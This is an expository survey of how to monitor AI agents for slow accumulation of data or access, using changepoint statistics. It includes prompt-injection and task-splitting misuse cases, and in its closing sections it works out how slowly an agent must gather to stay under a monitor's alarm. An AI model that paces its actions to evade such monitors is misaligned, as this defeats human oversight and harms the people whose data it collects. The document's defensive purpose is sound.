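# Detecting AI agents that gather data or access in small, ordinary-looking steps

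## Slow accumulation and what a monitor can see

Slow accumulation is the gathering of sensitive data or access through many steps, each too small to trigger a security rule. Designers of military databases studied the problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when their concern was a patient authorised user. It has returned because organisations now give AI systems their own access to files, databases and the web, and those systems take so many steps that no one inspects each one.

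### Agents, trajectories and logs

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as file reads, database queries and web requests. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes how a language model reasons about the goal, picks an action, gets the result back and repeats this loop until the task is done. Suppose an analyst asks an agent which customers are likely to cancel. The agent might look up the layout of the customer database, write a query, read the rows that come back, open two spreadsheets and save some notes to a memory that it will consult next week, while the analyst receives only a one-paragraph answer. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of every step that came before that answer, with the inputs and results of each.

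Checking only the agent's answer for private details would protect little. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the query, the returned rows, the material passed to a tool and the notes in memory can each expose data that never appears in the answer, and that notes from one session can appear in another session with a different user. A monitor therefore has to read the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's steps. A monitor here means any program, model or person that reads this record and can raise an alarm.

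The monitor usually gets a tool-call log, with one entry per call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for how software reports its activity, specify that each entry should record the operation, the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call failed, the type of error. The wider list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* adds identifiers for the agent, the conversation and the data source, and counts of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A monitor can use these fields to reconstruct what the agent did, on whose behalf and roughly how much text it processed.

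By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are sensitive, bulky and sometimes subject to regulation. The arguments and results of a tool call are opt-in fields. A monitor that runs on a default log can therefore detect that an agent called a database tool forty times, but not which rows came back. The list of fields also has none for data sensitivity, so an organisation that wants its monitor to identify restricted records must supply the labels itself, for instance by matching the data-source identifier against its own catalogue. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the contents in separate storage with separate access controls and putting only a reference in the log.

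Identifiers determine which actions a monitor can add together. A total kept for each conversation resets when a new conversation opens, and a total kept for each agent misses what one operator gathers across ten agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as the three main ways to see what agents are doing.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor may be able to read it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. This could help detect slow accumulation, because a plan may appear in one sentence of reasoning long before it shows up in the counts.

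Agents are easier to watch than employees in one respect, because developers can build them to record their own activity automatically and in detail. However, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes, they act at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. Identifying abnormal activity in the logs also requires a baseline, the distribution of behaviour expected when nothing is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose several comparisons with a baseline in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, including the number of tool calls that a single request sets off. A more telling comparison flags users whose consumption is well above the baseline without a matching rise in finished tasks, since reading twice as many files is a poor reason for an alarm if the agent has twice as much work.

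### The aggregation problem

In database security, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues use "aggregation" to mean that a collection of items carries a higher classification than any item in it (*NCSC Technical Report*, a survey for the US National Computer Security Center). The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Their example of a communications network shows the reason more clearly. An attacker gains little from learning that one or two circuits are down, but a complete list of outages may reveal that the whole network temporarily depends on a single point.

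Classifying every entry would be simple, but the agency could then hardly use its telephones. Ashby and colleagues treat such policies as a trade-off between secrecy and getting work done. The same trade-off is why a stricter rule for single steps does not solve the problem. Suppose a rule raises an alarm whenever one query returns more than *c* restricted records. An agent that makes *n* queries and never exceeds the limit can collect up to *n* × *c* records without an alarm. With a limit of 50, 400 queries yield as many as 20,000 records. Cutting the limit to 10 reduces that to 4,000, but software can easily make more queries to compensate. The lower limit would also block people and agents who have a good reason to retrieve 11 records at once.

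Ashby and colleagues found the same gap in the controls of their day. A database view, which is a stored query that exposes only part of the data, can limit how many items a user sees at once, but ordinary views don't record what the user has already seen. Auditors can find that history in the access records afterwards, but the survey concluded that a determined adversary can easily evade auditing by gathering data slowly and carefully. Complete protection would require the system to track everything each user has already seen, a task that had "seemed insurmountable". Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, nevertheless proposed an accounting method for it, aimed at queries that "nibble" at a secret and at large requests broken into less conspicuous ones. In present terms, they wanted a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier steps or sessions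 to judge the next one.

Some database researchers thought the whole policy unsound, and their objection is still a good one. If every entry in the telephone book is harmless, the agency needs to specify what it is protecting. That might be the size of its staff, the strength of one department or the names of a few specialists, and each would require a different count. The designers of a monitor for agents have to make the same choice before it can add anything up.

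The gap also arises in chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures agent *i*'s leakage as the mutual information I(O<sub>i</sub>; S<sub>i</sub>), which is how much its output O<sub>i</sub> reveals about its private data S<sub>i</sub>. A designer can cap each agent's leakage separately, so that I(O<sub>i</sub>; S<sub>i</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>i</sub>. The analysis shows that even when every agent passes a check against its own cap, the chain's final output can leak much more than the caps suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

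### What accumulates

Records, such as telephone book entries, are the simplest case. The monitor needs to count the records read, preferably only distinct ones, since reading the same file ten times reveals no more than reading it once. The accounting method of Motro and colleagues did this by tracking which rows a user had already received.

A password, an access token or a new role reveals little in itself, but it matters because of what the agent can reach next. Measuring the set of systems and data that the agent could open with everything it now holds would be better than counting credentials, because one administrator's password may give more access than a hundred read-only accounts. The agent may have some of this access before its first step. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

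Partial facts are the hardest to track because no single item has to be sensitive and there may be very few items. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes scenarios in which several agents each hold one harmless table. One table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third contains insurance claims. An agent that queries all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably watching for heart trouble.

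Across 119 scenarios, the questioning agent succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases when the other agents merely reasoned step by step about each request. Patil and colleagues had given it a correct plan, so this figure is closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. They then had the defending agents estimate what the questioner already knew and what it might be after. The defenders blocked 89–97% of sensitive queries, but the success rate on benign tasks dropped to 53–62%, from 65–76% with the simpler reasoning. Benign tasks suffered because honest analysts also put facts together, and a monitor that reacts to combination alone will stop a good deal of ordinary work.

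### Why an agent accumulates

An agent can accumulate data or access without an attacker directing it. *SafetyDrift* (2026) opens with a routine request to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, which is reasonable, and then reads customers' emails, where it finds personal details that are arguably necessary for context. Steps like these can lead an agent to cross a boundary without anyone asking it to. Here the cause is a shortcut or carelessness about what the task needs. An agent pursuing its own aim could leave much the same log, but it might also choose its steps to stay under a known limit.

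Another cause is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants commands in the web pages, emails or documents an agent reads. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product-review page with hidden instructions for a visiting agent to make a payment. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, an attacker can also place content in the agent's memory through an ordinary interaction, and the agent may retrieve it and act on it in later sessions. The first suspicious read can therefore come long after the message that caused it.

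Sometimes an agent's operator is the wrongdoer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly thirty organisations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators split their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and hid the purpose from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent harvested credentials, used them to gain further access, and used that access to extract private data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers other malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

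Which evidence is most useful depends on why the agent is accumulating data or access. If it is taking a shortcut, its written reasoning may show this. If it was hijacked, the log may contain the page or email that redirected it, but only if contents were recorded. Written reasoning is likely to help least when an operator splits the work into small tasks, because the model may have no bad purpose within any single task for its reasoning to reveal. A monitor must then rely on actions, volumes and identities, and the volumes may mean little until someone has linked the accounts.

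### Errors, delays and a running example

A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags an agent whose behaviour still follows the baseline, and it misses a detection when an accumulation finishes without an alarm. The monitor in *SafetyDrift*, for instance, detected 94.7% of violations, missing about one in nineteen, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of clean cases.

For an agent that works for months, the time to a false alarm or a detection is more informative than the rate of either, because almost any useful monitor will eventually raise a false alarm and almost any lasting change will eventually trip it. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm, and a longer one is better. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the accumulation and the alarm. A monitor that needs less evidence to raise an alarm has a shorter delay but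 also a shorter run length, since such evidence also turns up by chance. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 trajectories for testing monitors, describes a similar tradeoff in practice, where an early halt disrupts normal work and a late one may come after the harm is irreversible. Intervening before any single step is plainly wrong may help, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests for that with 1,000 trajectories whose early steps look acceptable in isolation but prepare for a later violation.

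Suppose, for the rest of this discussion, that an agent normally touches a restricted record in 1% of its steps. It has permission to do so, and its work sometimes requires it. At some unannounced point, the rate rises to 2% and stays there. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that the monitor is given the exact 1% baseline. Both assumptions make detection easier than it would be in practice, because real agents tend to open related files in bursts and their work changes from week to week.

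The change can't be detected from any single step. A rule that flags every restricted record has an average run length of 100 steps before the change. After the change, it raises an alarm after 50 steps on average, but the event that triggers it looks exactly like those that triggered the earlier false alarms. A rule that ignores permitted reads never raises an alarm.

Counting helps a little. A monitor can divide the trajectory into blocks of 100 steps and raise an alarm when a block contains at least two restricted records. Under the baseline, about 26% of blocks do, so the average run length is about 380 steps. If the change falls at the start of a block, the expected detection delay is about 170 steps. Raising the threshold to five records increases the average run length to about 29,000 steps, but the delay grows to nearly 2,000, by which time the agent has touched about 40 restricted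 records, compared with 20 expected under the baseline. Block counts also discard evidence, because the next count starts at zero whether the last block had four restricted records or none. Methods such as CUSUM and e-processes avoid this loss by carrying evidence forward from step to step.

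## Sequential tests and changepoint detection

A monitor updates a sequential test after each observation and may stop it at any time. The test scores each step and adds up the scores. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the step is under the suspected behaviour than under the baseline. In the running example, a restricted record is twice as probable under the suspected behaviour (2%) as under the baseline (1%), so it scores ln 2, or +0.693. Any other step is slightly less probable under the suspected behaviour (98% against 99%) and scores ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102, so it takes about 68 ordinary steps to cancel one restricted record.

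The mean score determines how quickly evidence builds up. Once the rate is 2%, the mean is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about +0.0039 per step. This is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the baseline, which is the average evidence each observation gives for the new behaviour over the baseline. Under the baseline, the mean is about −0.0031. The total therefore drifts down before the change and up after it, though chance can move it the other way for hundreds of steps.

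### Wald's test

A monitor that adds up scores needs a rule for when to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) provides one, the sequential probability ratio test, which sets two boundaries for the total. If the total reaches the upper boundary, the monitor stops and classifies the agent as accumulating data or access. If it reaches the lower boundary, the monitor stops and accepts the baseline. Otherwise, it adds the score for the agent's next step.

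The error rates the designer will accept determine where the boundaries go. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, β the probability of a miss, and ln A the upper boundary. Every trajectory that ends at the upper boundary, however long it is, is at least A times as probable under accumulation as under the baseline. Together, these trajectories have probability 1 − β under accumulation and α under the baseline. So 1 − β ≥ Aα, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning at the lower boundary, ln B, shows that B must be at least β/(1 − α).

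Wald advised using these limits as the boundaries in practice. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) find that this approximation can raise error rates only slightly above their targets. With target error rates of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate is at most 1.01%.

The boundaries don't depend on the 1% and 2% rates, which affect only how long the test runs. By Wald's identity, the expected total at the stopping point equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the mean score per step. With both error rates at 1%, the boundaries are about ±4.6, and the test takes about 1,150 steps on average to detect a 2% rate and about 1,440 to clear an agent whose rate is still 1%. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 3,100 steps for the same error rates.

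### A field test on port scanners

Jung and colleagues applied Wald's test to port scanning, a real case of information gathering. A port scanner is a remote computer that tries one address after another on a network, looking for machines to break into. Each attempt is an ordinary connection request, and legitimate visitors sometimes try an unused address too, but scanners fail much more often because they don't know which machines exist.

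The test assumed that 80% of a benign visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failed attempt therefore added 1.39 to the total, and each successful one subtracted 1.39. With error rates set at 1%, four failures in a row were enough to cross the upper boundary. The test counted only the first attempt at each address.

The data were day-long connection logs from two research laboratories. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with about 6,000 machines, received 15.6 million connections from 190,928 remote hosts. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), with about 200 machines, received 161,122 connections from 29,528 hosts. Both laboratories already ran Bro, an intrusion detection system, set to flag any host that tried 20 addresses.

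Wald's test caught all 122 scanners that Bro had flagged at Berkeley and all 7 at ICSI. It needed an average of 4.0 attempts at Berkeley and 4.3 at ICSI, and never more than 6. It also flagged 659 of the 692 Berkeley hosts that Bro had not flagged but that Jung and colleagues suspected of scanning. Of the hosts they considered benign, it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 (1.2%) at Berkeley and none of 96 at ICSI. Of those 33, 29 were web crawlers and proxies, and the crawlers were in fact scanning the site, though harmlessly.

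Jung and colleagues also compared the test with Bro and with Snort, another intrusion detection system. By default, Snort flagged any host that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. Excluding worms and connections to blocked ports, Wald's test found 96% of the known and suspected scanners at Berkeley, compared with 15% for Bro and 13% for Snort. Part of the reason is that Wald's test counts attempts regardless of how far apart they are. Spreading attempts over hours therefore doesn't help a scanner evade it, whereas a rule with a 60-second window misses slow scanners.

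The labels are the weak point of these results. Nobody knew which of the unflagged hosts were scanning, so Jung and colleagues classed a host as suspect if its connections to at least 80% of the addresses it tried had failed. The test measures almost the same property, and they call their own argument "nearly circular". The 129 scanners that Bro had already flagged are better evidence, but they were the most conspicuous.

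The test has two gaps that also matter for agents. It keeps a separate total for each remote address, so it can't detect a scan split across many computers. Successful connections also lower the total, so a scanner that makes enough of them could escape detection, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge.

Port scanners are easier to detect than slow accumulation. With the assumed success rates, each attempt by a scanner provides 0.83 units of evidence on average, more than 200 times as much as a step in the running example. This explains nearly all of the difference between needing five attempts to detect a scanner and 1,150 steps to detect the agent in the running example.

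### Page's CUSUM

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but an agent may work normally for months before it starts to accumulate data or access. If a monitor kept adding up the scores without a lower boundary, the total would be around −31 after 10,000 ordinary steps. Once the rate rose to 2%, the total would need about 8,000 more steps just to get back to zero.

E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor updates its total by the rule

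S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + ℓ<sub>t</sub>),

where ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the score of step *t*, and raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold *h*. Good behaviour can bring the total down to zero but can't build up credit below it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that S<sub>t</sub> is also the largest total that the monitor could get by starting its sum at any earlier step, or by not starting at all. CUSUM therefore considers every possible changepoint at once, while storing only a single number. The older control charts of Walter Shewhart, which Page was trying to improve on, judged each measurement separately, much like a security rule for single steps.

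The threshold guarantees an average run length of at least e<sup>h</sup>. One way to prove this is to imagine a gambler who receives one dollar before every step and bets all their money on that step touching a restricted record. The money doubles if it does and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 if it doesn't. This bet is fair under the baseline, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. After *n* steps the gambler has received *n* dollars, so their expected holdings are also *n* dollars.

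Suppose the gambler stops on reaching e<sup>h</sup> dollars. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable, so the expected number of dollars received must equal the expected fortune at the stop, which is at least e<sup>h</sup>. The gambler receives one dollar per step, so the expected number of steps is also at least e<sup>h</sup>. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives this argument in one line.

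The gambler's fortune is a well-known statistic named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts. Its formula is R<sub>t</sub> = (1 + R<sub>t−1</sub>) × L<sub>t</sub>, where L<sub>t</sub> is the likelihood ratio before taking the logarithm. CUSUM tracks only the gambler's most successful dollar, which can't be worth more than all the dollars together. It therefore reaches the threshold no earlier than Shiryaev-Roberts does, so it has the same guarantee.

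After the change, the total rises by the KL divergence per step on average, so the expected detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the KL divergence. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that this is close to the best possible delay. He measured delay in the worst case, over every possible changepoint and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero when the change begins. As the average run length grows, the best achievable delay under this measure approaches the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the same limit for CUSUM. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he proved his result by treating CUSUM as a collection of one-sided Wald tests. Veeravalli and Banerjee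 recount that George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's measure for any run length.

Lorden's worst-case criterion may be too pessimistic for an agent that has already worked for months. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure minimizes the average detection delay when the change comes after a very long time.

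### The running example solved

Suppose the organisation accepts one false alarm per million steps. Then *h* = 13.8 is high enough, because e<sup>13.8</sup> is about a million. If the rate is 2%, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 13.8/0.00391 = 3,530 steps. By then the agent has touched about 35 more restricted records than it would have at the baseline rate. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, each with a test built for that rate.

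| New rate | Evidence per step | Expected delay (steps) | Excess restricted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 96 | 9 |
| 2% | 0.00391 | 3,530 | 35 |
| 1.2% | 0.000190 | 73,000 | 146 |
| 1.1% | 0.0000489 | 282,000 | 282 |

An agent that jumps to 10% is caught within 100 steps, while one that rises only to 1.1% can continue for more than 250,000 steps and collect about 30 times as many excess records. Gathering slowly therefore yields more in total, which is the basis of the square-root limit on undetected gathering.

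CUSUM is better than counting in blocks. With the same average run length as the five-record block rule, it roughly halves the detection delay, to about 1,000 steps.

The guarantee of e<sup>h</sup> also greatly understates the average run length here. If the steps are independent and the baseline is 1%, the average run length at *h* = 13.8 is around 400 million steps, not one million. A threshold of about 7.8 would be enough for a million and cut the delay at 2% to about 2,000 steps. However, Shin and colleagues warn that finding such a tight threshold requires a known, stable baseline or plenty of data from normal operation. A designer without either has to use the higher threshold and accept a longer delay.

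### When the new rate is unknown

Defenders won't know in advance how fast an agent will accumulate restricted records. Suppose they use a CUSUM built for a rate of 2% and the agent's rate rises to 1.2%. The mean score is then 0.012 × 0.693 − 0.988 × 0.0102, or about −0.0017. The total keeps drifting back down to zero, and only a chance cluster of restricted records will set off the alarm. This takes about 1.6 million steps, compared with 73,000 for a test built for 1.2%, and the agent collects more than 3,000 excess records by then. The mean score becomes positive only when the rate passes 1.44%.

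A CUSUM built to detect a very small rise is slow to catch a large one. If built for 1.1%, it needs about 1,600 steps to catch a jump to 10%, instead of 96, because it gives so little weight to each restricted record.

A mixture test is a good compromise. It runs several detectors, each built for a different rate, and raises an alarm when their average reaches the threshold. Shin and colleagues show that averaging preserves the guarantee on the run length, for the same reason that a stake split between fair bets is still a fair bet. With ten equally weighted detectors, the average reaches a million by the time any one of them reaches ten million. In the worst case, this adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the log of the threshold for the best-suited detector and lengthens its delay by a sixth. Detecting a rise to 2% then takes about 4,100 steps, and detecting a rise to 1.2% takes about 85,000 instead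 of 1.6 million. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how far the possible new behaviours lie from the baseline.

The monitor could instead estimate the new rate from the log as it runs, using a generalised likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues point out that a direct version needs more memory and computing time with every step, and that limiting it to a recent window requires choosing the window's size. A short window would discard the older evidence left by slow accumulation.

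### Looking after every step

Ordinary significance tests aren't valid if a monitor checks the data repeatedly. The chance of a p-value below 0.05 when the baseline is true is one in twenty only if the analyst tests once, on a sample whose size they chose beforehand. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result is certain to reject a true baseline eventually.

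An e-process removes this restriction. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has an expected value of at most 1 under the baseline, no matter when the monitor stops. For example, if a gambler starts with one dollar and bets only that dollar and its winnings at fair odds, the gambler's fortune is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α under the baseline is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often it checks.

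Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a much stronger guarantee than a long average run length, but Shin and colleagues note that a changepoint monitor with this guarantee typically has a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For an agent that runs indefinitely, they propose the e-detector, which adds up e-processes started at successive steps or takes the largest of them. Its expected value under the baseline is at most the number of steps so far. Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM are both e-detectors when the distributions before and after the change are known.

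E-detectors also limit the chance of an early false alarm, which a long average run length alone does not. A monitor that raised a false alarm on its first step half the time and otherwise waited two million steps would have an average run length of about a million. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold *b* has a probability of at most *t*/*b* of a false alarm in the first *t* steps. With a threshold of one million, the chance of a false alarm within 10,000 steps is therefore at most 1%. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, so they too are unlikely to raise one in far fewer steps than their average run length.

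Ramdas extends the bound to periods whose length depends on the data, which is useful for agents because their sessions end when the task is done. If sessions average 500 steps and the total resets at the start of each one, the chance of a false alarm in any one session is at most 500 in a million. The designer can also count only the steps that expose the agent to sensitive data. The false-alarm allowance then grows with each database query, for example, but not while the agent formats a spreadsheet.

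Finally, e-detectors don't require independent steps. The bet in the running example remains fair, or favors the baseline's side, as long as the chance of a restricted record, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1%. That chance can vary below 1% and depend on the past in any way.

### Proposals for language models and imprecise baselines

Several researchers proposed methods of this kind for AI systems in 2026. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) suggests that operators monitor a deployed language model much as a factory monitors a production line. The operator reduces each interaction to a score for some property, such as reliability or safety, estimates the score's normal behaviour and applies a changepoint rule. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. To detect slow accumulation, the operator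 might use the number of new restricted records in a session as the score. Xie reports no experiments and acknowledges that a fixed distribution before the change and another after it will often describe the data poorly, because users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops and developers update the model.

An operator who has just installed a system may have very little normal data for estimating a baseline. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) replaces the exact baseline with a small calibration sample. At each step, the monitor uses past data to pick a pattern that seems to have become more common, then bets that the next item will show more of it than the calibration sample does. In one version, a language model suggests patterns in the form of yes-or-no questions.

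Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI system. The adaptive monitors generally detected changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure, and 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms. In the restaurant test, the share of reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The version with the language model soon started checking for ambience, and it detected the change only slightly later than a monitor that had been given the true direction of the change.

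Thirty examples would not be enough for rare events, though. At a 1% rate, a sample of 30 steps contains no restricted records 74% of the time. A sample of 1,000 steps contains ten on average, but about 22% of the time it contains seven or fewer. A monitor that took 0.7% as its baseline and looked for a doubling would then raise a false alarm roughly every 50,000 steps at *h* = 13.8, rather than at most once per million. The formal guarantee of Zhou and colleagues holds only in the limit as the calibration sample grows.

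A safer approach is to assume only that the baseline lies within a range. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) allows only bets that do not gain on average under any distribution in the range. In its example, a simulated agent tries to step right on a windy grid, and the model puts its chance of success between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is acceptable, because even at 85% it returns 0.995 times the stake on average. In the true environment the agent succeeds 95% of the time, so the average return is 1.065 times the stake and evidence against the model builds up. In experiments with 925 monitoring tasks across 23 environments, the paper's mixture of monitors detected mismatches faster and missed fewer of them than existing methods.

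This caution delays detection in the running example. If the baseline could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the monitor has to treat 1.5% as innocent. A rise to 2% then provides only about 0.00077 units of evidence per step, and detection takes about 18,000 steps instead of 3,530. By then, an agent that started at 1% would have collected about 180 excess records. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) offers an alternative for baselines with unknown parameters, which reverses the usual problem. The designer fixes the delay that the organisation can tolerate and then makes false alarms as rare as possible.

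### Where agent logs break the assumptions

The figures for the running example depend on a stable baseline, a known alternative and independent steps, none of which is a safe assumption for an agent.

Dependence between steps, such as the habit of opening related files in bursts, is the most obvious problem. Suppose restricted records still make up 1% of all steps under the baseline, but always come in bursts of five. Each burst adds about 3.5 to the total, so a few close together will trigger an alarm. At *h* = 13.8, the average run length drops from around 400 million steps to less than 30,000. E-detectors don't prevent this unless someone changes the bet, because after the first record in a burst the chance of another is far above 1%.

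The monitor could count each run as a single event, which makes it more plausible that the events are independent. Runs start in 0.2% of steps, and detecting a doubling to 0.4% takes about 18,000 steps. That is five times as long as when the records arrive one by one, because the agent has provided fewer independent pieces of evidence. A model that accurately predicts which files belong together might shorten this delay somewhat.

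An unstable baseline is harder to fix, because a new assignment can look just like the start of an accumulation. If an analyst's agent moves from sales forecasts to insurance claims, its rate of restricted records may rise from 1% to 2% for a legitimate reason. CUSUM will correctly detect the change, but the alarm will be useless. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) was motivated by a similar problem in port scanning. Hosts and services come and go on many networks, so a failed connection doesn't necessarily mean that the visitor was guessing.

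Re-estimating the baseline from recent steps would adapt the monitor to new work, but it could also hide a slow accumulation by gradually making it part of the baseline. Separate baselines for different kinds of task are probably better, as long as the agent can't influence the task label.

The alternative hypothesis has unknowns besides its rate. An agent might keep reading restricted records in exactly 1% of its steps but choose records that together reveal much more. A test that counts records can't detect this, however well its threshold suits the baseline. Mixtures and learned patterns let a monitor find more kinds of changes, but only if those changes show up in the data it receives.

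Unlike the machines in Page's factories, an agent or operator may also react to the monitor. The run-length guarantee of Shin and colleagues still holds in that case, because it assumes nothing about the changepoint or what follows it. The detection delay has no such guarantee, because an operator who knows roughly where the threshold lies can choose how fast to gather data or access, and thus which row of the table applies.

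## How much an agent can gather without an alarm

An operator who chooses the pace of gathering still faces a limit, because a larger total leaves more evidence. The largest excess over normal reading that can stay hidden grows as the square root of the number of steps. In the running example, an agent that would normally read 10,000 restricted records in a million steps could read about 520 more without being detected.

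### The square-root limit

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the baseline rate and ε the excess rate, so that the agent touches a restricted record in a fraction p<sub>0</sub> + ε of its steps. The average evidence per step is the KL divergence:

KL = (p<sub>0</sub> + ε) ln[(p<sub>0</sub> + ε)/p<sub>0</sub>] + (1 − p<sub>0</sub> − ε) ln[(1 − p<sub>0</sub> − ε)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)].

When ε is small, the first half of this sum is about ε + ε²/(2p<sub>0</sub>), and the other half is about −ε + ε²/(2(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)). The plain ε terms cancel, which leaves

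KL ≈ ε² / [2p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)].

The evidence from each step is therefore proportional to the square of the excess rate, so an agent that halves its excess rate leaves a quarter as much evidence.

Over *n* steps the agent collects X = nε excess records, and the monitor collects n × KL, or X²/[2np<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)], in evidence. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches the threshold *h*. Solving for X gives the limit:

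X ≈ √[2nh p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)].

If *n* is a million steps, *h* is 13.8 and p<sub>0</sub> is 1%, X is about 520, which would raise the agent's rate from 1% to 1.05%. Over 100 million steps, the limit is about 5,200. The agent can therefore hide ten times as many records by taking a hundred times as many steps, but the excess falls from 5% of the baseline count to 0.5%.

The square root comes from chance variation. Under the baseline, the number of restricted records in a million steps has a standard deviation of about 100, which also grows as the square root of *n*. An excess of 520 is more than five standard deviations, but it raises no alarm because the monitor is set to require very strong evidence. An analyst who examined the same log only once and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm would flag any excess above about 230.

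The limit also depends on the baseline rate. If the agent's normal work required a restricted record in only 0.01% of its steps, the limit for a million steps would drop from 520 to fewer than 60. If its work never required one, the first restricted read would be conclusive. Removing permissions that an agent rarely uses therefore makes the remaining misuse easier to detect, as well as putting some records out of reach.

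A limit that shrinks as a share of the agent's work can still permit serious harm. The formula counts records regardless of how sensitive they are. A set of 520 medical files may belong to 520 different patients, and a single credential may be enough to do damage. With only a statistical test, the total an agent can gather without an alarm also keeps growing for as long as it works. A fixed cap on the total would stop that growth.

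### Hiding a message in noise

The same limit first became well known in research on covert communication, where a sender tries to hide that she is transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a sender, Alice, who shares a secret codebook with a receiver, Bob. A warden, Willie, listens on a noisy radio channel and tries to tell her signal from the noise. An agent's legitimate use of restricted records corresponds to that noise.

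Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can send on the order of √n bits in *n* uses of the channel while Willie's test does barely better than guessing. If she tries to send more, either Willie detects her almost certainly as *n* grows or Bob can't decode the message. The proof is similar to the derivation above. The error probabilities of Willie's best test add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. That distance is at most √(n × KL/2), and KL is again quadratic in the strength of the signal. They point out that Alice can still send a significant amount in total, even though her rate per use of the channel tends to zero.

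Their standard for "hidden" is much stricter than the one behind the figure of 520. They require the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss to add up to nearly 1, the sum Willie would get by guessing. If the sum must be at least 0.9, the formula allows only about 20 excess records in a million steps of the running example. Between 20 and 520 excess records, the log contains useful evidence, but not enough for a monitor that must keep false alarms very rare. It could still justify a minor response, such as a closer look at the agent's next task.

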